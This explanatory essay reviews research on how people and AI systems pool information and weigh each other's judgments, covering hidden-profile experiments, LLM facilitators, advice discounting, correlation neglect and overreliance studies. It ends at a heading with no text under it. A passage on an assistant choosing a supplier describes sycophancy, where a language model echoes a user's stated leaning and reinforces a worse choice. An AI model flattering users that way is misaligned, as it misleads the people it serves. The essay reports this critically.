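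An ordinary conversation may not help. Suppose the manager and the AI each mention any fact they have with probability 0.3. A fact that only one of them has then comes up with probability 0.3, while a fact that both have comes up with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, because it is left out only if both omit it. On average, the conversation will include 4 × 0.51 = 2.04 advantages of B and 0.51 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.71 of A, so it will tend to favour B even though A is better. The manager will come to prefer A only if the AI mentions both of the facts she lacks, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

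This arithmetic is one half of Stasser and Titus's *biased sampling model*. In a group of *n* members, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 1 - 0.7ⁿ. For a group of four, that is 0.76, or 2.5 times the probability for a fact only one member knows. For a pair, the ratio is 1.7, so two people, or a person and an AI, should be less affected by this bias than a committee.

### Why exchanging the facts is not enough

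The other half of the model concerns preferences. People more easily remember facts that support their current choice, and they feel expected to argue for it in a discussion. The option with the most early support therefore tends to win. In the experiment by Stasser and Titus, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who had the most supporters, or tied for the most, before anyone spoke. The seven groups that chose A when each member had only some of the facts all happened to include at least two members who favoured A from the start.

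Early preferences also affect how people judge the facts they do hear. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had participants work without a live discussion. They read their own partial facts about job applicants and then a record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever found the best applicant, even though nobody pressed for a quick decision. The paper's explanation is that people judge new facts by how well they fit the view they already hold.

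Researchers are less sure how much harm comes from repeating what everyone knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how good their decisions were. That suggests repetition does harm mainly by using up time. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes more of the harm to repetition itself, because people fail to correct for having heard the same argument several times. If that effect were large, the amount of shared information discussed should also have affected decisions in the professor experiment.

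Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, estimated how much people lose by making poor use of what their teammates tell them. Twenty-nine teams of five tried to solve an art theft by text chat. Each member had one public clue and one private clue, and together the clues made the culprit obvious. After five minutes, 66% of the participants named the right person. A statistical model that had only each participant's own clues reached 49%, and one that also used the messages the participant received reached 77%. So the chat helped, and better use of it might have added 11 percentage points. That estimate is somewhat generous, because the researchers tuned the model on the same data. The reason for the loss is also unclear. The version of the model that most often matched people's answers gave teammates' information 0.45 times the weight of the person's own, but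 the version with the best statistical fit gave it 0.95 times the weight.

### Remedies for human groups

Paying people for good decisions does not solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, participants had money at stake, and the experimenters made sure they all wanted the same things from the options. Groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. In Steiner's terms, much of the loss must come from coordination.

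Disagreement is a more promising remedy. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a choice among four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best applicant, and groups whose members disagreed did better. Stasser and Titus had expected the same from their third condition, which split members between B and C, but only 2 of 17 groups chose A. With so few groups, Stasser and Titus could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

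When nobody disagrees, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favourite. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that this led to better decisions than free discussion but more personal conflict, which can make the decision harder to carry out. It also cautions that the benefit may shrink when the facts are more heavily stacked against the best option.

It also seems to help if members know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave three-person groups a crime to solve. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had some clues that nobody else had, groups that included people who knew each other did best. The strangers had mostly added up their opinions, while the others had pooled their information. People who know each other may have a better idea of who is likely to know what. *Why Groups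 Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which draws on a 2004 review, recommends making members aware of what the others know. It also recommends asking people to recall the relevant facts before the meeting, because they are then more likely to mention the ones that only they have.

In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) reasoned that people will look harder for missing facts if they think the evidence can prove one answer right than if they think they are only comparing opinions.

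### Language models as facilitators

Some of these remedies need someone to run the discussion, and professional facilitators are expensive. In two experiments published in 2026, a language model did this job. In both, the model had access to the conversation but to none of the facts participants had received, so it could improve the discussion but couldn't supply the answer.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2. Some groups had no help, and others saw a message at the start asking them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either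 an untrained human or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds.

Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without help. This may be partly because GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. But the groups' decisions did not improve. The middle column of the table shows how many groups would have chosen the best city if they had added up the facts they mentioned.

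| Help | Mentioned facts favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% |
| One message at the start | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o as facilitator | 63% | 23% |

The differences between the rows could be due to chance. The differences between the columns are large and separate two parts of the process loss. With GPT-4o's help, 37% of groups never brought up enough facts to favour the best city. Many others did but still chose a different city. The group's choice was almost twice as strongly linked to the score of the runner-up, which was every member's likely first favourite, as to the score of the best city. These groups seem to have asked mainly whether their favourite still looked good, much like the readers of the complete discussion record in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment.

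*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. In the study, 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty job, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. After each new chat message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to post a summary, nudge a quiet member, or argue for an alternative to the emerging favourite. It intervened only if the score was high enough. It wrote to the whole group in one condition and to each member privately in another. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the best candidate, which is what picking a name at random would achieve. In each of the GPT-5 conditions, 26 of 46 groups (57%) did.

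Better information sharing explains only part of this gain. Each group held six private ratings of the best candidate, two per member. Groups without help mentioned 1.7 of them on average, groups with private messages from GPT-5 mentioned 1.9, and groups with public messages mentioned 2.3. Only public messages raised the number significantly, yet both kinds of help raised accuracy by the same amount. Even with public messages, groups left most of the private ratings unmentioned.

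The way Córdova and colleagues counted successes may explain more. They counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. GPT-5 may sometimes have helped two members who had the right answer persuade the third. Alsobay and colleagues required only a majority, so persuading the third member would not have changed their results.

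The experiments differ in other ways that could matter. The job candidates had a clear scoring rule, so a member with the facts could prove the answer, while the merits of a city were more open to opinion. In the groups choosing a job candidate, each member's facts favoured a different person, so members had reason to disagree from the start, whereas all five members of the groups choosing a city started with facts that favoured the same wrong one. GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4o and, unlike GPT-4o, argued against the emerging favourite. These two experiments can't show which difference was decisive. They do suggest that a model can play devil's advocate with less social friction than a colleague would cause, since participants with GPT-5 rated the mutual respect in their group no differently from participants without it.

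### Loafing and complacency

Facilitators that call on silent members are partly a remedy for *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Members have less reason to try if they expect the rest of the group to do the work or think nobody will notice their contribution. The counterpart in a human-AI pair is *complacency*, where the person checks the AI's work less carefully than the task requires because the AI is usually right.

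A good AI gives people a strong reason to be complacent. If it is right in 96% of cases, someone who checks 25 of its answers will find one error on average, or fewer if they can't spot every error. A human colleague who notices someone slacking may complain or stop covering for them. An AI's suggestions normally keep coming at the same quality whether or not anyone reads them, so the person gets no warning that they have stopped catching its errors.

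Complacency can't explain the whole shortfall, though. A person who accepts every AI answer without looking scores the same as the AI alone, so complacency can pull a pair below the better of the two only when the person is the stronger one. In the four clinical studies without synergy, clinicians fell short mainly because they overrode a stronger AI, so they would have scored higher if they had been more complacent.

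### When the AI holds some of the facts

GPT-4o and GPT-5 acted as neutral chairs in the facilitation experiments, but an AI adviser is more like a group member with its own information. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead teams of three followers through hidden-profile puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each leader worked with six human teams and, separately, with AI agents as followers. The followers, human or AI, held clues that the leader lacked, and the leader had to draw these out and decide.

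Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems and those one standard deviation below average solved 10%, averaged over human and AI teams. Most of the variation between leaders remained after Weidmann and colleagues accounted for the leaders' own puzzle-solving skill, fluid intelligence and typing speed. Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for measurement error. Good leaders asked both kinds of follower more questions and had more back-and-forth with them, but the number of words they wrote made no difference.

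The AI followers had no status to protect and did not get tired, yet leaders' results varied about as much with them as with people. So a good part of the loss seems to come from the leader, who should be asking the others what they know. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams but not with AI teams, so a person may be able to skip some of the social effort when the other members are language models.

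In everyday use, a person has to both get facts from an AI and give it facts. The AI has only what the person types, uploads or connects to it. If the purchasing manager asks which supplier is better, her staff's experience with A won't affect the answer unless she mentions it, and she may not think to. Westby and Riedl note that people tend to assume others already know what they know. An AI assistant in a new conversation does not know about her staff's experience, though a colleague might well.

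The AI also has little information about what the manager doesn't know. Human groups do better when members know who knows what. An assistant that doesn't know what the manager has read may fill its answer with advantages from the public reviews, which she has already seen, and leave out the two from the manuals.

Early preferences may do even more damage with an AI than with a colleague. A colleague who favours another supplier will at least mention facts that support it, but language models tend to agree with the user, which is called *sycophancy*. If the manager starts by saying she is leaning towards B, a sycophantic assistant will list B's four advantages, all of which she already knows, and make her more confident in the worse choice. Much as group members can recall facts before a meeting, she could give the assistant everything she knows about both suppliers without stating her preference,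 then ask what else would matter.

An AI can also do something no committee member can: if the relevant facts are in a file, it can list all of them on request, which raises the chance of mentioning a fact from 0.3 to nearly 1. The manager would then know all nine advantages, and because she makes the decision, A would win by five to four even if she told the AI nothing. She would still have to give the new facts their full weight, which most of GPT-4o's groups failed to do.

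Listing everything works for a file but not for the rest of what a language model has learned. In a hidden-profile experiment, each member has a page or so of facts, nearly all of them relevant, and the group could read them all aloud in a few minutes. A model's training covers far more than any person knows, so almost all of the model's information is unshared, and almost none of it bears on the choice between two suppliers. The pair has to find the few facts that do, but the manager doesn't know what information the model could provide, and the model lacks the details of her situation that determine which facts are relevant.

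## How people weigh the AI's opinion against their own

Many AI systems give people only an answer, perhaps with a probability or a short explanation, and no facts to compare. The person must then decide how much weight to give that answer relative to her own view. Two people who disagree have the same problem, and psychologists have worked out when discussion should help.

### Two people and one screen

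Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, gave pairs of people a visual task. Two displays, each with six striped patches, appeared one after the other for 85 milliseconds each. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought had the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer, and then they learned which display was right.

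A person's *sensitivity* in this task is how steeply their answers improve as the contrast difference grows. Bahrami and colleagues compared each pair's sensitivity with four models of what two people can tell each other. In the table, s₁ is the stronger member's sensitivity and s₂ the weaker member's. The last two columns give the pair's sensitivity as a multiple of s₁.

| What the two exchange | Pair's sensitivity | If s₂ = s₁ | If s₂ is a quarter of s₁ |
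|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Choices only, but they learn who is better and follow that person | s₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How confident each is | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| What each saw and how reliable each one's eyesight is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.03 |

To derive the formula for sharing confidence, suppose the true contrast difference is *d* and each person perceives *d* plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Sensitivity is s = 1/σ. A person's confidence is the perceived difference divided by σ, so it averages *d* × s and has a standard deviation of 1. If the pair adds their confidences, with opposite signs for opposite displays, the sum averages *d* × (s₁ + s₂). Its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of independent errors add. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives *d* × (s₁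 + s₂)/√2, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The pair beats its stronger member if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₁, where s₁ is the stronger member's sensitivity and s₂ is the weaker member's. This simplifies to s₂/s₁ > √2 - 1, so the weaker member needs more than about 41% of the stronger member's sensitivity. For example, if the stronger member is right about 90% of the time on displays of a given difficulty, the weaker one must be right more than 70% of the time.

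Unequal pairs do badly in this model because a person's confidence depends on both what they saw and how well they see. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. An umpire with sharp eyes who saw the foot slightly over the line can be exactly as confident as one with poor eyes who saw it well behind. The sharp-eyed umpire's opinion deserves more weight, but someone who knows only how confident each umpire is can't tell which one has the sharper eyes.

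The results fit the confidence model best. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivities did significantly better than the stronger member alone. In the second, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one or both people's displays on randomly chosen trials. Pairs still gained when both had the same noise, but not when only one did. Most of the pairs whose weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse than the stronger member alone. Two further experiments tested whether the gain came from talking or from learning the right answers. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than the stronger member alone, while pairs who talked but never learned the right answers still gained.

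Nobody in the second experiment knew whose display was noisy, so the pairs could not have deferred to the member with the clearer display. But someone who works with an AI can often look up its accuracy, which should protect her from the losses in the confidence model if she uses the information.

### Discounting advice

Research suggests that people give too little weight to advice, a tendency psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. In a typical experiment, a person makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. If she first values a house at $300,000 and the adviser says $400,000, she will typically settle on about $330,000. Across many experiments, people move about 30% of the way towards the advice, although averaging the two estimates would often be more accurate.

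A person who discounts advice loses little accuracy when the adviser is about as good as she is, but much more when the adviser is a far stronger AI. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, moving halfway toward the adviser's estimate would halve her expected squared error. Moving only 30% of the way still reduces it by 42%, which is most of the benefit. If the adviser's expected squared error is instead a quarter of hers, the best she can do is move 80% of the way, which reduces her error by 80%. Moving 30% of the way reduces it by only 49%, leaving her final estimate with about twice the squared error of the adviser's.

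Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that advice from seven artificial advisers improved 89 people's decisions in a perceptual task, but by much less than it could have. The shortfall was especially large with the best advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some worse, some were overconfident or too cautious, and some expressed confidence that was a poor guide to their accuracy (University of Milano-Bicocca, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 2026).

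Zonca and colleagues trace the loss mainly to two errors. People gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and they failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to each decision. The university's account compares the second error to admitting that an adviser usually knows more, "but not in this particular case". Both errors persisted even when the researchers told participants how good they and the adviser were, so not knowing the adviser's quality can't be the whole cause.

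### Counting the same evidence twice

Bahrami's model and the house example both assume that the two parties' errors are independent, but a person and an AI often rely partly on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes certain test results into account. She adjusts the recommendation for those results and so counts them twice. Treating two opinions as independent when they share evidence is called *correlation neglect*.

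Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, develop this idea into a model of a question with two equally likely answers. The evidence consists of many small clues, or cues. The person has some of them and the AI has some, possibly including the same ones. Each adds up its own cues into *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Log-odds of zero mean 50-50, and larger values in either direction mean more certainty. Four quantities then determine how well the pair does:

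- **Evidence strength** is how informative a party's cues are in total. Call it *h* for the human and *m* for the AI. A party with strength *h* has log-odds that average *h* in favour of the right answer, with a standard deviation of √(2*h*). It is right with probability Φ(√(*h*/2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above the mean.
- **Overlap**, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.
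- **Awareness** is how much of this overlap the human takes into account, from 0 (full correlation neglect) to 1.
- **Trust**, *t*, multiplies the weight that she gives the AI's log-odds. At *t* = 1 she gives them the full weight that her beliefs about the overlap justify, and below 1 she discounts them.

She adds the two log-odds together with weight *u* on her own and *v* on the AI's, and picks the answer that the total favours. She is right with probability Φ(*r*), where

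*r* = (*uh* + *vm*) / √(2(*u*²*h* + *v*²*m* + 2*uv*λ*m*))

The numerator is the average push towards the right answer, and the denominator is the noise. The last term under the root is the penalty for shared evidence, because an unlucky cue that both parties have misleads them both. If she doesn't know about the overlap, *u* = 1 and *v* = *t*. With no overlap and full trust, the formula reduces to the fourth row of Bahrami's table, in which two people exchange everything relevant.

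If a human has strength 1 and an AI has strength 4, with an overlap of 0.1, trust of 0.285 and no awareness, the numerator for the pair is 1 + 0.285 × 4 = 2.14. The denominator is √(2 × (1 + 0.325 + 0.228)) = 1.762.

An ideal decision-maker with the same two log-odds would use *u* = (*h* - λ*m*)/(*h* - λ²*m*) = 0.6/0.96 = 0.625 and *v* = *h*(1 - λ)/(*h* - λ²*m*) = 0.9/0.96 = 0.9375. She would weight the AI 1.5 times as heavily as her own evidence, while the real person weights it less than a third as heavily.

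| | *r* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | √(1/2) = 0.707 | 76.0% |
| AI alone | √(4/2) = 1.414 | 92.1% |
| Pair | 2.14/1.762 = 1.214 | 88.8% |
| Ideal pair | 4.375/2.958 = 1.479 | 93.0% |

The pair shows large augmentation and no synergy, like the average pair in which the AI is stronger. Most of its loss comes from low trust. If the person raised her trust to 1 and still ignored the overlap, she would score 92.9%, almost as much as the ideal pair. If she became fully aware of the overlap but kept her trust at 0.285, she would score 90.8%, because an aware person also gives her own evidence less weight when a stronger AI shares some of it.

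Even the ideal pair gains less than a percentage point over the AI. Combining log-odds also loses a little information, because neither party can see which cues the other's total contains. If they could share their individual cues and count each once, they would score 93.5%.

### Three regions

The model has thresholds at which the best decision-maker changes. For someone who ignores overlap, the pair beats the human alone when

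*m* > *h* × (*t* + 2λ - 2)/*t*

If λ is at most 1 - *t*/2, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any informative AI helps. With full trust, a weak AI can therefore do harm only if the person already has more than half of its cues. With trust of 0.285, the person must already have more than 86% of them.

The pair beats the AI alone as long as

*h*² + (2*t* - 1)*hm* - 2*t*λ*m*² > 0

With *h* = 1, λ = 0.1 and *t* = 0.285, this holds until the AI's strength reaches 1.86 (83% accuracy). With full trust, it holds until the AI is about 96% accurate.

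These two conditions divide all possible pairings into three regions, which Kong and colleagues call *impairment* (the human does best alone), *complementarity* (the pair does best), and *automation* (the AI does best alone). As overlap grows, the complementarity region shrinks from both sides, and at full overlap the pair can at best tie with the better of the two. A person who weighted everything correctly would always do at least as well with the AI as the better of the two alone. Impairment and automation therefore come from how people use the evidence, except when the AI already has all the human's information.

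More trust raises both thresholds. It makes a weak, redundant AI more harmful, but it also lets the pair keep up with a stronger AI. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI, and a person who ignores overlap can be better off distrusting a weak one.

### How a better AI can make a pair worse

In the impairment region, the pair's accuracy can fall as the AI improves. Suppose a person has ten equally informative cues and correctly gives each the same weight. Her total strength is 1, so she is right 76.0% of the time. An AI has only one of these ten cues, so it is right 59% of the time. The person fully trusts the AI and doesn't realise that its opinion adds no new information, so she counts that cue twice. The cue's noise then has too much influence, and her accuracy falls to 75.2%.

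If the AI now learns two more of her cues, its accuracy rises to 65%. But she then counts three cues twice, and her accuracy falls further, to 74.8%, which is almost the lowest it can go. As the AI learns more of her cues, the weights even out again. Once it has learned all ten, she counts every cue twice and gives the same answers as she would alone.

With full trust, double-counting reduces a person's sensitivity by at most about 6%, however large the overlap, so without overtrust it can't explain pairs that do far worse than the human alone. Overlap also limits how much an AI can help. In the model, a person who is 76.0% accurate alone reaches only 76.6% with a fully trusted AI that is 76% accurate and shares 90% of her cues, but 80.7% with an AI that is only 69% accurate and shares none of them.

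Developers can't count on larger models to reduce the overlap between what the AI knows and what the person knows. If an AI learns cues at random from a fixed pool, the person will, on average, know the same share of the AI's cues as of the whole pool, whatever the AI's size. Training an AI specifically on what people miss could reduce the overlap.

### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from *ChatBench*, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and stated their confidence, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

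Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% before they saw the AI's response to 82.4% after. With GPT-4o, the pair scored 85.1% and the AI alone 88.4%, so this pairing falls in the automation region. Workers corrected 51 of GPT-4o's errors but changed 89 of its right answers to wrong ones. With Llama, the pair scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The estimate of trust was 0.285, with a 95% interval of 0.246 to 0.322, so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of its proper weight. They still followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, since even heavily discounted evidence can outweigh a weak opinion. A rule based on the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question would have followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%, slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the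 workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake.

The low figure may partly reflect a lack of information rather than distrust. Kong and colleagues calculated the strength of the AI's evidence on each question from its accuracy over as many as 50 attempts, but the workers saw only one response and didn't know that record. Someone who can't tell which answers are reliable will respond too little to differences in reliability, even if she trusts the AI as much as she should on average.

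The other estimates are much less certain. Awareness was 0.315 by one method and 1, the highest possible value, by another, although both reject the hypothesis that people ignored the overlap completely. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama by the method Kong and colleagues prefer, but 0.48 and 0.37 by the other, which reverses the order of the two models. By the preferred method, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. Higher overlap in mathematics is plausible because people and models learn the same procedures, but the data don't show with any precision how much people double-counted.

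### Radiologists who gained nothing on average

Stronger evidence of double-counting comes from professionals. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The August 2026 revision covers 227 radiologists, some of whom read the same cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers scored each assessment against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

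The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since their stated probabilities moved towards its predictions. Seeing the predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones do worse.

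Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people's only error is giving the AI too little weight, its predictions always improve their decisions, just as moving 30% of the way towards good advice is better than not moving. For the predictions to make decisions worse, people must make another error, such as treating the AI's reading and their own as independent when both come from the same X-ray. A radiologist who finds a faint shadow slightly suspicious may take a similar reading from the AI as confirmation, although both readings are based on the same shadow. The model that best fitted the data included both errors.

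This experiment used an AI from research published in 2019, so the results are a better guide to how experts combine evidence than to what current systems can add. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring draws the practical lesson that a slightly less accurate AI can make a better partner if it is trained on information the human lacks.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a later fact-checking experiment that found a different reason for underweighting. People judged whether statements were true while seeing the probability GPT-4o gave. When GPT-4o was confident, they would have done better to copy it. They responded to its predictions about as strongly as they should have, but they overestimated the quality of their own information, which explained almost all of the problem. A choice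 between two answers depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so someone who gives her own evidence 3.5 times its proper weight makes the same choices as someone with a trust of 0.285. Telling people how good the AI is might help someone who trusts it too little, but would probably do little for someone who overrates her own evidence.

### Following advice that is wrong

In other experiments, people have followed AI far too readily. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and used a model that got nearly all of them wrong, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. Participants could always decline to answer.

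In the three experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of questions right on their own and 9.2% with access to the AI. In the experiment that also measured confidence, people averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

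Financial incentives helped a little. In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the fourth of five experiments, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
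| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more right. But at these rates, the average person would still lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it. The effect on declining was just as strong in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

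Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the decision to delegate may still have been sensible. Participants had no record of the model's answers about films, and someone who knows that AI usually answers factual questions well has a reason to accept its answer about a film she barely remembers. The researchers also chose questions that this model gets wrong. When they tried newer models, all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore don't show that AI lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, but they do show that people rarely notice when a question is one the AI can't answer reliably, and that seeing its answer stops them from recognizing that they don't know.

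### Why the same person makes both mistakes

The film experiments put people in a different situation from the research on discounting, which may be why the findings seem to contradict each other. In studies of advice, people usually form their own opinion before they see the adviser's. In the film experiments, many people had little or no opinion to defend, and nobody had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

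A single fixed weight can cause both errors. Suppose a person with a trust of 0.285 faces a question with two possible answers, and the AI seems 95% sure of one. The AI's log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. She multiplies this by her trust to get 0.84, which corresponds to a probability of 70%, so she will follow the AI unless she is more than 70% sure of the other answer. If their evidence is independent and the AI really is right 95% of the time, she should follow it unless she is more than 95% sure of the other answer.

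On a film question, she might be 55% sure of the right colour but switch to a wrong one because the AI confidently names it. This is overreliance. On a diagnosis, she might be 80% sure of a wrong answer and keep it, even though the AI gives the right one with well-founded confidence. This is underreliance. She discounts the AI's opinion by the same amount both times, which is too little for the film question, where its confidence is no guide to its accuracy, and too much for the diagnosis.

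Raising or lowering her overall trust in the AI would replace one error with the other. With full trust, she would accept the right diagnosis, but she would also give up the right colour even if she were 90% sure of it. The clinicians who assessed bleeding risk made both errors on the same task, sometimes keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right and sometimes giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

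To avoid both errors, she has to change the weight from case to case. Zonca's participants failed to do this even when they knew how good each adviser was. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy would not have helped her with the film question either. She needed to know that language models are unreliable about details that people see but seldom write about. People can learn some of these weaknesses by seeing results, and an interface can point out others or make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. If the AI's stated confidence is misleading, even a person who weighs it perfectly will go wrong.

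## Choosing the task and dividing the work

Someone who can't rely on the AI's stated confidence may still be able to check its answer, though how well this works depends on the task. Human groups often do worse than their best member, but on a few kinds of task they regularly do better than any member working alone. A human-AI pair might do the same on similar tasks.

### Puzzles that groups solve better than their best member

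The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied one such task, called *letters-to-numbers problems*. Each letter from A to J stands for a different digit from 0 to 9, and the solver has to identify all ten in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters and receives the answer in letters, then guesses what a letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right.

A well-chosen sum can reveal which digits several letters stand for. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all the letters from A through J and receives the answer EC knows that E is 4 and C is 5. A group member who thinks of this can explain it in a sentence, and the others can check it by adding up the digits.

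In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin and three colleagues compared groups of two to five people with the best of an equal number of people working alone. This is a demanding test because the best of several individual results is partly due to luck. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best individual.

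Pairs performed at the same level as two separate people, according to Scientific American, while groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) found a similar pattern on puzzles in which letters replace the digits of a sum. Groups of three did better than pairs and better than the best individuals.

It isn't clear why the third person matters. Perhaps two people who disagree about a deduction need someone else to check it. Two people are sometimes enough, since the pairs in Bahrami's visual experiment did better than their stronger member. But a task on which groups of three excel may not suit a pair.

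### What makes a right answer easy to prove

Letters-to-numbers problems have high *demonstrability*, meaning that someone who has the right answer can easily prove it to someone who does not. In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed four conditions for demonstrability in human groups. Each can also fail when one member is an AI.

| Condition | How it can fail with an AI |
|---|---|
| Members agree on a system for solving the problem | A manager and an AI judge job applicants by different standards |
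| They have enough information to solve it | The AI lacks facts that the manager never typed in |
| Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a right answer | A patient can't follow the AI's argument for a diagnosis |
| Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others | An image classifier gives a probability but no reasons |

The third condition separates solving a problem from checking a solution. Amir, Amir and colleagues tested it in *The more the merrier* (2018) with two classes of problem that were about equally hard to solve. One class has solutions that are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku, and the other has solutions that are hard to check, such as a claim that a certain move wins a board game whatever the opponent does. People were significantly better at recognising both right and wrong solutions when the solutions were easy to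 check.

In some tasks, such as guessing the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, one counterexample can prove an answer wrong, but no number of examples can prove it right. "Even numbers in order" fits, but so does "any increasing numbers". In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) gave rule-finding problems to groups of four and to sets of four individuals. The groups did as well as the best individual at avoiding implausible rules, but only as well as the second-best at finding the correct one. On tasks like this, a person and an AI might catch each other's clear mistakes without agreeing on the right answer more often.

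A language model complicates the fourth condition. Demonstrability helps a human group because the member with the right answer usually has the better argument. A language model can also argue fluently for a wrong answer, so finding its reasoning convincing doesn't mean a person has recognised a right answer.

High demonstrability can also limit synergy. If anyone can check an answer by running a program's tests or adding up a column, the AI can do so before it answers, leaving the person few errors to catch. Demonstrability should therefore help a pair most when the check requires something the AI lacks, such as the manager's knowledge of what her staff can already use.

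### Simple and complex tasks

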